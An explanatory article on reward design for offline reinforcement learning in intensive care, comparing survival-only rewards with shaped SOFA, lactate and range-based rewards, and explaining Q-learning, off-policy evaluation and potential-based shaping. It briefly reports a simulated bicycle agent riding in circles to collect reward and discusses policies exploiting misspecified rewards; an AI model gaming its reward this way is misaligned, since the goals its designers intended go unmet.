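# Mortality-only and shaped rewards in clinical reinforcement learning, and how to compare the values they learn

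## How hospital records become a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems that require a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. A program learns a rule for choosing actions from the reward, a number it receives after every step as a measure of how things are going. In medicine, researchers use the method to search past patients' records for better treatment rules, mostly in intensive care, where monitors and laboratory tests produce dense data. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 such studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them about drug dosing.

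Researchers have to decide what earns a reward. The earliest studies rewarded survival, and later ones added rewards for intermediate states such as normal blood gases. The choice matters because nothing else in the set-up distinguishes good care from bad.

Two tasks come up often. The first is treating sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the organs. Doctors must decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical version with four-hour time steps and five dose levels for each treatment, including zero, which gives 25 possible actions per step. The second task is choosing the settings of a mechanical ventilator, the machine that breathes for a patient who cannot. Too little support leaves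 the organs short of oxygen, while too much volume or pressure injures the lungs.

### One patient, hour by hour

In this invented example, doctors put a 64-year-old woman with pneumonia on a ventilator at eight in the morning. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025), part of a European project to build a decision aid for ventilation, divides stays like hers into one-hour steps, and the example uses its version of the task.

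At nine o'clock her *state* is a list of 26 values, including oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood, blood pH, blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, age and weight. The *action* is the combination of six ventilator settings that the staff choose for the next hour: the control mode (by volume or by pressure), the breaths per minute, the volume of each breath, the driving pressure, the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out, and the share of oxygen in the gas. For example, the staff might raise the oxygen from 50 to 60 percent. At ten there is a new state and a *reward* for the past hour. An *episode* is the whole series of hours until she comes off the ventilator or dies.

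Hospital records have gaps and conflicting readings. The latest blood gas result may be hours old, so Yousuf and colleagues carry the last value forward. When an hour has several conflicting readings, they choose one using a ranking of measurement methods, or take the median if the ranking doesn't settle it. They treat a gap of six hours or more in the ventilator data as the end of an episode.

The learning method also assumes that the state contains everything in the patient's past that bears on what happens next. Statistics alone cannot confirm this, and the results can be sensitive to how the state is defined. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the measurements of sepsis patients into 100 clusters and used the cluster as the state. When they repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the new treatment recommendations agreed with the original ones only 26 percent of the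 time. Leaving out how sick a patient is causes a bigger problem, because sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and die more often, which makes the treatment appear to cause the deaths.

Clinicians have long used scores to summarize how sick a patient is, and reward designers have borrowed them. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems (lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and brain), for a maximum of 24. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that SOFA's inventors meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict death, although high scores do go with high mortality. The 2025 revision they describe moved several thresholds, so the same patient can score differently under the old and new versions. APACHE II, which runs from 0 to 71, is designed to describe a patient's first day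 in intensive care. According to *External validation of the intensive care national audit & research centre (ICNARC)*, up to 60 of those points come from 12 physiological measurements in the first 24 hours, and the rest from age and severe chronic illness.

The data mostly come from a few public collections. MIMIC holds the records of a single Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, which has 94,458 intensive care stays according to *M3*, a paper on searching it with language models. Many sepsis studies used its predecessor, MIMIC-III. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) introduced eICU, which covers more than 200,000 admissions across the United States. HiRID comes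 from the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland, and has almost 34,000 admissions with an entry every two minutes, according to PhysioNet, the site that hosts it. Yousuf and colleagues pooled all three and ended up with 12,572 patients and 1,252,505 hours of ventilation, about 100 hours per patient.

### Returns, Q-values and the Bellman update

A *policy* is a rule that gives a treatment for each state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol that can include more detail about the individual patient. The doctors and nurses in the records also followed an unwritten policy of sorts, called the *behaviour policy*.

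To compare policies, one needs a single number for a whole stay. That number is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor*, γ, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a patient's stay ends 72 hours from now, and the only reward comes then, 100 points for survival or −100 for death. With γ = 0.99 per hour, survival is worth 0.99⁷² × 100 now, or about 48.5 points.

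Nobody knows at nine in the morning how the stay will end, so the *Q-value* of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is an expected return, the average over what could happen after taking that action and then following the policy. If one in five patients like her dies, and every stay lasts the same 72 hours, the Q-value is 0.8 × 48.5 − 0.2 × 48.5, or about 29.

The program does not have to wait for the end of a stay to learn such values. The value of this hour must equal this hour's reward plus the discounted value of the next hour, a relation that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman. Q-learning, the classic algorithm, turns it into an update. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, write it out as follows, with s′ for the next state and a′ for the actions available there:

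Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and the learning rate, α, sets how much of the gap to close. Suppose the current estimate for raising the oxygen at nine is 40, there is no reward during the hour, and the best action at ten has a value of 50. The better-informed estimate is then 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, and with α = 0.1 the old value moves from 40 to 40.95. Over many passes through the records, the outcome at the end of each stay comes to influence the estimates for its first hours. There are too many combinations of 26 measurements to store in a table, so a neural network usually estimates the Q-values by regression instead.

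Riachi and colleagues note that Q-learning converges to the correct values if every action is taken in every state infinitely often, but hospital records fall far short of this condition.

### Why rarely tried treatments look too good

A program learning a board game can try a strange move and learn from losing, but it may not experiment like this with a patient's ventilator. It has to learn *offline*, using only stored records. These records cover a small part of the possible actions. Yousuf and colleagues divided the six ventilator settings into ranges chosen by clinicians, which gave 26,880 combinations, but only 1,870 of them occurred in the data.

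The network still produces a Q-value for the other 25,010 by extrapolating from what it has fitted. Some of these guesses are too low and some too high, but the update takes the *maximum* over actions, so the high ones enter the calculation and spread to the values of earlier hours. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* why this is much worse offline. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program would try the overrated action and observe its true value, which it can't do when it learns only from records.

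Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the highest SOFA scores. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so aggressive treatment had low learned values. Withholding treatment had a higher learned value, although the records contained almost no examples of it, with good or bad outcomes.

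Kumar and colleagues propose a remedy called conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training that lowers the Q-values of actions the current policy is likely to choose and raises those of actions clinicians took. An unusual treatment then keeps a high value only if the records contain solid evidence for it. With a strong enough penalty, the policy's estimated *average* value in each state is very likely to be no higher than its true value, though the Q-value of a single action can still be too high.

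### Judging a policy without using it

The next step is to estimate how well the policy would do, again without trying it on patients. This is called *off-policy evaluation*, and two methods dominate.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) learns a fresh set of Q-values for the one policy under test. The target of each regression looks much like the Q-learning update:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

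FQE replaces the maximum with an average over the actions that the policy π would take in the next state, weighted by their probabilities. After enough rounds, the average value across the patients' first hours is the estimate for the policy. FQE needs no model of how clinicians behave, but it is slow because every policy needs a new series of regressions. It also depends on extrapolation wherever the policy departs from the records. Yousuf and colleagues ran into this problem when they converted broad ranges of ventilator settings back into exact numbers. With all but one conversion method, FQE either badly overestimated the values or did not converge.

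*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) fits no Q-values. It goes back to the patients' actual returns and gives more weight to those whose treatment resembled what the policy would have done. For each patient i, the weight wᵢ is a product over all time steps:

wᵢ = Πₜ [ π(aₜ | sₜ) ÷ b(aₜ | sₜ) ]

estimated value = Σ wᵢGᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here b(a | s) is the probability that clinicians would choose that action in that state. It has to come from a separate model because nobody knows the true behaviour policy. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) explains that the estimate is biased in small samples and approaches the truth as the data grow.

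Multiplying the ratios across time steps can produce extreme weights. Over 100 hourly steps, a ratio of 1.1 at every step gives a weight of almost 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives less than 0.00003. The whole estimate can then depend on a handful of patients. If the policy allows only one action per state, a single different choice by the clinicians makes a patient's weight zero. Of Gottesman and colleagues' 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had nonzero weight under the learned policy. Their stays were also unusually short, at 3.7 time steps compared with the normal 13. One weighted estimator ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, because the only patients with nonzero weight under it were those well enough to have needed neither fluids nor vasopressors.

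Larger databases have not solved this problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drug treatment after stroke, reports an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients and a largest weight of 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate.

Tang and Wiens tested both methods in a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate the true value of each policy. They trained 96 policies, ranked them by each method and compared the rankings with the true one by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. FQE reached 0.89 and WIS 0.74. A "doubly robust" method that combines the two should in theory improve on both, but it reached only 0.64. The Q-values left over from training scored lowest, at less than 0.3, which is a reason for caution in using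 them to judge how good a policy is. The simulator made evaluation easier, because the simulated clinicians chose treatments at random, so every action had plenty of data, and no episode ran longer than 20 steps.

Recent studies tend to use more than one estimator. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four, and *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses both FQE and a doubly robust estimator with capped importance ratios.

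### What the records leave open

All of these methods estimate the total of whatever reward the designer specified, so even a perfect estimate is no help if the reward represents good care poorly. Riachi and colleagues point out that a designer has to translate a goal such as "improve this patient's health" into a function of states and actions, and cannot always tell whether a program trained on that function will achieve the goal. Gottesman and colleagues want clinicians to have a say in the choice of reward, for instance on whether keeping vital signs in range leads to fewer deaths. But the records contain only what the staff did and what happened to the patients, not how much reward an hour of normal blood pH should earn relative to a patient's survival.

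The size of a Q-value depends on the scale of the reward, so higher values don't show that one reward is better than another. Multiplying every reward by ten makes every Q-value ten times larger but leaves the best policy unchanged. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, with 100 points for survival and minus 100 for death, the physicians' policy is worth about 30. Yousuf and colleagues score the clinicians in their ventilator data at −8.83, under a reward that subtracts a point for every hour and adds points for safe readings and for days off the ventilator. These scores are in different units, so they don't show that the sepsis physicians gave better care. The same problem arises when two rewards are applied to the same patients. To find out which set of values follows the goals of treatment more closely, researchers need to judge both by the same measure of good care, and they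 have to defend that measure on medical grounds.

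## What a survival-only reward teaches

The best-known survival-only reward comes from the AI Clinician, a system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*). It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not. The discount factor is 0.99.

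The AI Clinician is now eight years old. Newer systems have replaced its table of 750 states with neural networks, but its kind of reward is still in use. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating differential privacy in deep reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, give 15 points for survival, −15 for death and nothing in between. Two studies from 2026 compare a new reward design against this kind of reward. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls it "a widely used baseline", and Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, apply it with ±100 points to sepsis, ventilation and dialysis.

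### What the value means

The size of the reward makes no difference to the best policy, so the arithmetic is easiest with 1 point for survival and −1 for death. Suppose a patient will survive with probability p under some policy, and T steps of the episode remain. The expected final reward is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), which equals 2p − 1. Discounting multiplies this by γ once for every step after the first, so the value of the patient's state, V, is

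V = γᵀ⁻¹ (2p − 1)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the survival probability is easy to recover. A value of 0.6 means that p is 0.8. Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, makes the same observation and adds that discounting makes the values opaque. How opaque depends on the number of steps:

| Time left in the episode | Weight of the final reward (γ = 0.99) | Value if p = 0.8 | Value if p = 0.65 |
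|---|---|---|---|
| 18 four-hour steps (3 days) | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 97 one-hour steps (about 4 days) | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The first row matches the three days of records that the AI Clinician uses per patient. The second matches the average ventilation episode in the data of Yousuf and colleagues. Most of the gap between the rows comes from step length. Dividing the 97 hours into four-hour steps would give about 24 steps, and the final reward would keep 79 percent of its weight. Reusing γ = 0.99 from a four-hour system in an hourly one makes rewards shrink four times as fast over the same period. The hourly system would need a γ of about 0.9975 to keep the original rate.

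A value therefore mixes the chance of survival with the time until the outcome. In an hourly system, a patient with an 80 percent chance of survival and 97 hours until the outcome has a value of 0.23. A patient with a 65 percent chance and 18 hours until the outcome has a value of 0.25. Ranking these patients by value would wrongly suggest that the second is more likely to survive.

Discounting also makes the choice of rewards for survival and death affect which treatments are recommended. With 1 for survival and −1 for death, discounting pulls every value toward zero, which lowers the value of a long stay for a patient who will probably live and raises it for one who will probably die. Some studies give only a penalty for death, so a longer episode has a higher value at the same chance of survival. With 1 for survival and 0 for death, a shorter episode has the higher value. Without discounting,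 the same treatments would be optimal under all three schemes.

Nanayakkara proposes replacing the fixed discount with the patient's estimated chance of living through the next hour, which a separate network predicts from the state and the action. Release from intensive care counts as 1 and death as 0, so the value is the probability of leaving intensive care alive, however long the stay. Nanayakkara compared this method with an ordinary reward of ±1 on data from 18,472 sepsis patients, rescaling both sets of values to run from 0 to 1. Under the ordinary reward, the median value for patients in their last 24 hours before death was still above 0.75. The new method separated survivors from non-survivors much more clearly. Part of its advantage may come from the extra network, which was trained on a sample with many more deaths than the real data contain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the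 effect of the reward.

Some evidence also favors ordinary terminal rewards. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, gave 1 point for discharge and −1 for death, then sorted the clinicians' recorded actions into 20 groups by Q-value. Observed mortality fell steadily from the lowest-valued group to the highest. The two findings are compatible, because values can rank patients correctly on average and still be far too high for those who are about to die.

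### The case for counting only survival

Critics argued that the AI Clinician should give more weight to low blood pressure, a short-term danger in sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who invented the system, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that they chose 90-day survival as the reward because it "is what matters to patients". They agreed that avoiding low blood pressure is important, but pointed out that nobody knows the best target, since randomized trials comparing different targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality.

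They also argued that pursuing better short-term readings can do harm, and cited trials in which blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation improved but long-term survival was worse. In their view, doctors make this mistake too, commonly responding to low blood pressure or low urine output with more fluid, often too much, which can damage the organs later. A program rewarded for normal blood pressure could learn to do the same. A program rewarded only for survival would favor normal readings only if patients with such readings go on to live longer.

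A second advantage is simplicity, since the designer doesn't have to decide which measurements matter, what their safe ranges are or how many points each deserves. Riachi and colleagues consider such two-outcome rewards less likely to be misspecified than rewards based on the SOFA score. Death also doesn't depend on a threshold that could later be revised.

This simple reward ignores every outcome short of death. A patient who leaves in good health and one who leaves with failing kidneys after the same number of days earn the same reward. Riachi and colleagues note that the reward also leaves out secondary goals such as a shorter stay or lower costs. Nanayakkara points out that sepsis survivors often return to hospital and have a reduced life expectancy, so "not all survivors are the same". Xu and colleagues worry about policies that keep patients alive through aggressive treatment that seriously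 harms their health.

Survival is also not the aim of every treatment. Near the end of life, patients and families may choose comfort instead. For this reason, the AI Clinician's data exclude patients whose doctors stopped their vasopressors and who then died within 24 hours of the end of their records. This rule removes only the clearest cases of treatment that no longer aimed at survival.

### One signal for a whole stay

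A survival-only reward provides one piece of information per patient, however many decisions the staff made. Nanayakkara's data contain almost 2.6 million hourly steps but only 1,828 deaths, so 0.07 percent of the states are deaths. It is hard to tell which decisions in a long sequence deserve credit or blame for the outcome, which is known as the *credit assignment* problem. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this as its reason for adding rewards during the stay.

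The Bellman update carries the outcome back to earlier decisions, but slowly, because the value at each step is updated only from the step after it. If the program goes through each record in chronological order, the outcome moves back one step per pass, so it takes 97 passes to reach the first hour of an average ventilation episode. Along the way, it mixes with the outcomes of other patients who were in similar states. A dose given on the first morning gets credit only if the patients who received it tended to move into states from which more people survived.

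A survival-only reward makes small differences between treatments hard to detect. If a better dose at one step raises survival from 75 to 80 percent, and survival is scored 1 and death −1, the average reward rises by 0.1. Individual rewards have a standard deviation of at least 0.8, so the difference would reach twice its standard error only with about 560 patients on each dose, even if the two groups were otherwise alike.

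Hospital records rarely have that many patients for one dose in one state. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for the causes of its most surprising recommendations. One was for a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Clinicians most often gave patients in her state about 30 milliliters of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 milliliters and a vasopressor, although she showed no clear need for either, and the extra fluid could have collected in her lungs. In the training data, 161 patients in this state had received the usual treatment, and 13 of them died. Only six had received the recommended treatment, and all six survived.

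The program ranked six survivors out of six above 148 out of 161. But if the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would survive about 60 percent of the time by chance. Ji and colleagues found similarly small samples elsewhere. In the 100 states where clinicians had most rarely chosen the recommended action, they had done so an average of 6.4 times per state. In 99 of those states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressor, yet the policy recommended one in 87. Small samples cause problems under any reward, but worse ones when each patient contributes only a single all-or-nothing outcome.

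Because a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite the best care available, a program that learns only from outcomes may also attribute survival to useless treatments and death to good ones. Xu and colleagues call this "superstitious learning". The effect of luck would average out with enough data and with states that fully describe how ill each patient is. More data won't help if the states are too coarse. Liu and colleagues found that states which mix sicker and healthier patients bias the policy toward too little treatment.

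All-or-nothing outcomes also make policies harder to evaluate. Riachi and colleagues note that sparse rewards increase the variance of off-policy estimates. In the sepsis study where an average of only 25 test patients had any weight, the estimate could depend heavily on a single patient. Even if all 25 counted equally, one more death among them would lower the estimated value by eight points on a scale from −100 to 100.

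### Which deaths count

A survival reward needs a cutoff for counting deaths, and studies have chosen very different ones. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) counts deaths within a 48-hour window. Xu and colleagues count deaths before discharge from intensive care. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026), which combines mortality with pain relief in one of its policies, counts deaths up to 30 days after discharge. The AI Clinician counts deaths within 90 days, although its developers had to use in-hospital deaths when they tested it on a second database that did not record later ones.

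The cutoff for counting deaths changes the reward for many patients. In the Boston data used to develop the AI Clinician, 7.4 percent of patients died in intensive care, 11.3 percent in hospital and 18.9 percent within 90 days. A reward based on survival to the end of intensive care would therefore count as successes about six in ten of the patients who died within 90 days.

Xu and colleagues defend the early cut-off by arguing that a program should be judged only on outcomes it can control. If a patient dies 60 days after leaving intensive care, a penalty for that death could teach the program that stabilizing and discharging the patient was a mistake. Ji and colleagues examined a patient who had collapsed because of a large lung tumor and who died of lung cancer and pneumonia after the recorded part of his stay. Different doses of fluid and vasopressor would have been very unlikely to save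 him, but the 90-day reward still penalizes the doses he received.

The argument for measuring survival at a later date is that some harm takes time to appear. If too much fluid in the first days damages the organs, as Komorowski and colleagues warn, some of the resulting deaths will occur after patients leave intensive care. A reward that counts survival only until then would favor the treatment that caused those deaths.

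Deaths that no treatment could have prevented mostly add noise, which a larger database can reduce if the state includes the underlying illness. (The AI Clinician's states had no entry for the man's cancer.) More data cannot correct a reward that leaves out late harm. That is a good reason to prefer the longer period when the database is large and records what happened after discharge. In a small database, there may be so much noise that an earlier date gives better results.

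Measuring survival at a late date also creates a problem when the records stop early. The AI Clinician uses about three days of data per patient and attaches the 90-day outcome to the last recorded step. This keeps the reward from vanishing, since 90 days is 540 four-hour steps and a discount factor of 0.99 would leave less than half a percent of the final reward over that span. But it also treats a patient who is still in intensive care on day three as if the stay ended there.

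Ji and colleagues found that this distorts what the model learns about recovery. Because many records break off at the limit while patients are still very ill, the model learns that a very ill patient may leave at any moment. In five simulations of the lung cancer patient's stay under the learned policy, the patient survived to 90 days every time, and two of the stays ended within four hours. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors before discharge. In the data, 4.9 percent of the patients who were discharged and survived were on a vasopressor in their last time step, compared with 52.8 percent in the simulations.

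Komorowski and colleagues found that their model matched the data well. Simulated stays lasted 14.5 steps on average, compared with 14.4 in the data, and mortality was almost identical. Ji and colleagues replied that, despite the similar averages, the simulation produces too many very short stays, whereas real stays cluster around a typical length.

### Is mortality a good measure of ventilation?

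Yousuf and colleagues object that mortality is a poor measure of how well staff chose the ventilator settings, because a ventilated patient's survival depends heavily on the underlying disease and other chronic illnesses. Better settings may also help patients without saving any lives. Long ventilation raises the risk of lung injury, infection and a weakened diaphragm, so a patient benefits from coming off the machine several days earlier, but a reward of ±1 barely reflects that benefit.

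The first half of this argument, that mortality can be a poor endpoint, has weaker support than the second. Yousuf and colleagues cite two reviews for it, one on predicting whether patients will manage without the ventilator and one on how ventilation injures healthy lungs. Neither is mainly about the choice of endpoint. A 2002 paper by Schoenfeld, Bernard and the ARDS Network, a group that ran trials in severe lung failure, is more directly relevant. Yousuf and colleagues cite it for their use of ventilator-free days, which combine survival with time off the machine. Underlying disease affects how long a patient needs the ventilator as well as survival, so a measure of duration has the same problem.

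Mortality can also be useful for judging ventilation. The ARDS Network's 2000 trial, one of those Komorowski and colleagues cite against short-term goals, compared larger and smaller breaths. The larger breaths gave better oxygen readings at first, but more of the patients who received them died. But that trial compared two fixed strategies in randomized groups. A program that learns from records has to judge thousands of combinations of settings, hour by hour, in patients whose doctors chose the settings according to how ill they were. Mortality can show a large difference between two strategies and still give very little guidance on whether to change the oxygen or the pressure in the next hour.

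## Rewards for intermediate clinical states

Many designers add rewards during a patient's stay so that the algorithm can learn from more than one outcome per patient. After each step, a formula converts the latest measurements into a reward. Some formulas reward improvement, and others reward a good reading at every step while it lasts.

### The main formulas

Several later sepsis studies have reused a formula from Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Their program chooses fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Its intermediate reward combines the SOFA score for organ failure with lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. With a prime (′) for the value at the next step, the formula is

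r = −0.025 × [1 if SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0, otherwise 0] − 0.125 × (SOFA′ − SOFA) − 2 × tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

The last step of the episode gives 15 points if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not. The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 and −1. If a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 6 while lactate falls from 4 to 3 mmol/L, the SOFA term gives 0.25 points and the lactate term 1.52, for a total of 1.77.

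Raghu and colleagues used tanh so that the largest lactate changes, which were far bigger than the average change in their data, wouldn't outweigh the final reward. With tanh, a single change can add or subtract at most 2 points. They also write that a good reward should penalize high SOFA scores, but their formula barely does so. A patient whose score stays at 20 loses 0.025 points per step, the same as one whose score stays at 1.

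*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) keeps the 15 points for survival and a SOFA-based intermediate reward. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole formula for sepsis, with constants that clinicians set.

DeepVent, a program for ventilator settings, uses the APACHE II severity score instead. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give 1 point for 90-day survival and −1 for death. At every other step, the reward is the change in a shortened APACHE II score, A, divided by the score's total range:

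r = (A′ − A) ÷ (max A − min A)

A higher APACHE II score means a sicker patient, so this formula gives a higher reward when the patient gets worse. It appears this way in both the preprint and the conference version by Kondrup and colleagues. Their text describes a reward that "encourages continuous improvement of the patient vitals", so the formula is most likely a misprint, though only the program's code could confirm that. The slightly higher value they report for the policy trained with this reward doesn't show which sign they used. Anyone who reuses the formula would need A − A′ to reward improvement.

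Kondrup and colleagues removed two items from the score, the breathing rate and the share of oxygen in the inhaled gas, because including them might have favored normal values of both. A patient who is short of oxygen may need an abnormally high share for a while. They also dropped hematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, because too many values were missing. Nine items remained, including blood pressure, blood pH and level of consciousness.

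Another approach is to let the data decide how much each measurement matters. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* first trains a network to predict the probability of death, f, from the patient's current measurements. The reward is the fall in the log-odds of death from one step to the next:

r = log[f ÷ (1 − f)] − log[f′ ÷ (1 − f′)]

If the predicted risk falls from 20 to 10 percent, the reward is 0.81. A fall from 50 to 40 percent gives only 0.41, because the odds shrink by a smaller factor. The predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range, and log-odds spread them out. Across more than 186,000 steps, the rewards lay between −3 and 3.

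This is the study's entire reward, with nothing added for survival at the end. The researchers found that they could not reliably evaluate policies on mortality itself, so they made low predicted risk the objective. The predictor classified 73.1 percent of test cases correctly, which leaves plenty of room for a policy to lower the predicted risk without lowering the actual risk.

All three formulas look at changes. The *range reward* of Yousuf and colleagues looks at the current readings. It checks seven measurements against safe ranges that the team chose with experienced physicians, and divides the weights of those in range by the total weight of 12:

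r = Σ wᵢ × [1 if measurement i is in its range, otherwise 0] ÷ Σ wᵢ

| Measurement | Safe range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.3–7.45 | 2 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) | 55–80 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, blood sample (%) | 88–96 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, skin sensor (%) | 88–96 | 2 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood (mmHg) | 28–55 | 2 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | 60–109 | 1 |
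| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 70–109 | 1 |

A patient with a pH of 7.25, a heart rate of 115 and everything else in range earns 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75 points, for that hour.

Three of the seven measurements are about oxygen, and together they carry half the weight. The upper limits keep a program from earning points by giving ever more oxygen, which can do harm. But healthy people often have saturations of 97 or 98 percent and oxygen pressures above 80, so a patient whose lungs have recovered that far would lose half of the range reward, even on a low oxygen setting.

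Other reward designs use different ranges. For ventilation, *medDreamer* rewards a saturation of 94 to 98 percent and a mean blood pressure of 70 to 80, and gives a penalty half as large as the reward outside these ranges. It therefore penalizes a saturation of 90 percent and a blood pressure of 90, both of which the previous reward treats as safe.

### A reward with six parts

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), studied patients whose blood pressure had collapsed from sepsis and who were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Every hour, the study's program decides whether to add a second one, vasopressin. The paper describes the reward as a weighted combination of in-hospital mortality and changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose, with the weights given in a supplement.

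*OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the study for intensive care clinicians, lists the points that make up the reward. Death subtracts 20 points, and each hour of survival adds 1. A fall in SOFA over the next six hours adds 3. A fall in lactate over six hours adds 1, as does a fall in the norepinephrine dose over four hours. Another point is added if mean blood pressure was below 65 mmHg and reaches at least 65 within four hours.

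The reviewer objects that these rewards depend on scores several hours ahead, although Q-values already include the future, so the program counts some improvements more than once. Suppose a patient's SOFA score drops by one point and stays there. Each of the six hours before the drop has a lower score six hours later, so each earns 3 points, for a total of 18. The penalty for death is only 20. The list also contains no penalty for a rise in SOFA, so a patient who gets one point worse and then recovers earns 18 points more than a patient who was stable throughout.

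### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Rewards like this have caused unintended behavior outside medicine too. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap. A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a theorem on how to add rewards without this risk.

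Their method starts with a *potential*, Φ, a function that gives every state a number. It might be high for patients in good condition and low for those in danger. Once an episode is over, Φ must be zero. The designer then adds the following to the reward for each step from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that any policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and the other way round. The proof only requires adding up F over an episode. Take an episode of n steps that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, and discount each step's addition in the usual way:

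Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

…

Step n: γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)

The first term of each line cancels the second term of the next, leaving only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Because the episode is over, Φ(sₙ) is zero, so the additions sum to −Φ(s₀) whatever happened in between. The program cannot influence this amount because the patient was in state s₀ before it took any action.

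The same holds from any later state, so the new Q-value of an action in state s is the old one minus Φ(s). That amount is the same for every action in s, so the best action doesn't change.

However, shaping can change the ranking of *patients*. Suppose one patient has a value of 0.8 and a potential of 0.7, while a sicker patient has a value of 0.3 and a potential of 0.1. After shaping, their values are 0.1 and 0.2. The program would treat both exactly as before, but anyone who read the values as a measure of health would now think the sicker patient was doing better. Shaped values of this kind measure how much better a patient is likely to do than the potential already implies.

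Shaping speeds up learning. If a treatment moves a patient into a state with a higher potential, the program receives a reward at the next step, before the effect of the final outcome has propagated back through the whole stay. In the ideal case, Φ equals the true value of each state under the best policy. The best action in every state then has a shaped value of zero, and every worse action has a negative value. Nobody knows those true values, but a good prediction of survival could approximate them, so predicted risk is an attractive potential.

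Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse result that any addition without this form changes the optimal policy in some task, though not necessarily in every task. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give a simple version of the condition for the undiscounted case, where the added rewards along any path that returns to its starting state must sum to zero.

### Testing the clinical rewards

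The loop test is easy to apply to the formulas above:

| Added reward | Total for a loop, without discounting | Potential-based? |
|---|---|---|
| Change in SOFA | 0 | Only at γ = 1 |
| −0.025 for an unchanged SOFA above 0 | −0.025 per unchanged step | No |
| tanh of the change in lactate | Depends on the speed of each change | No |
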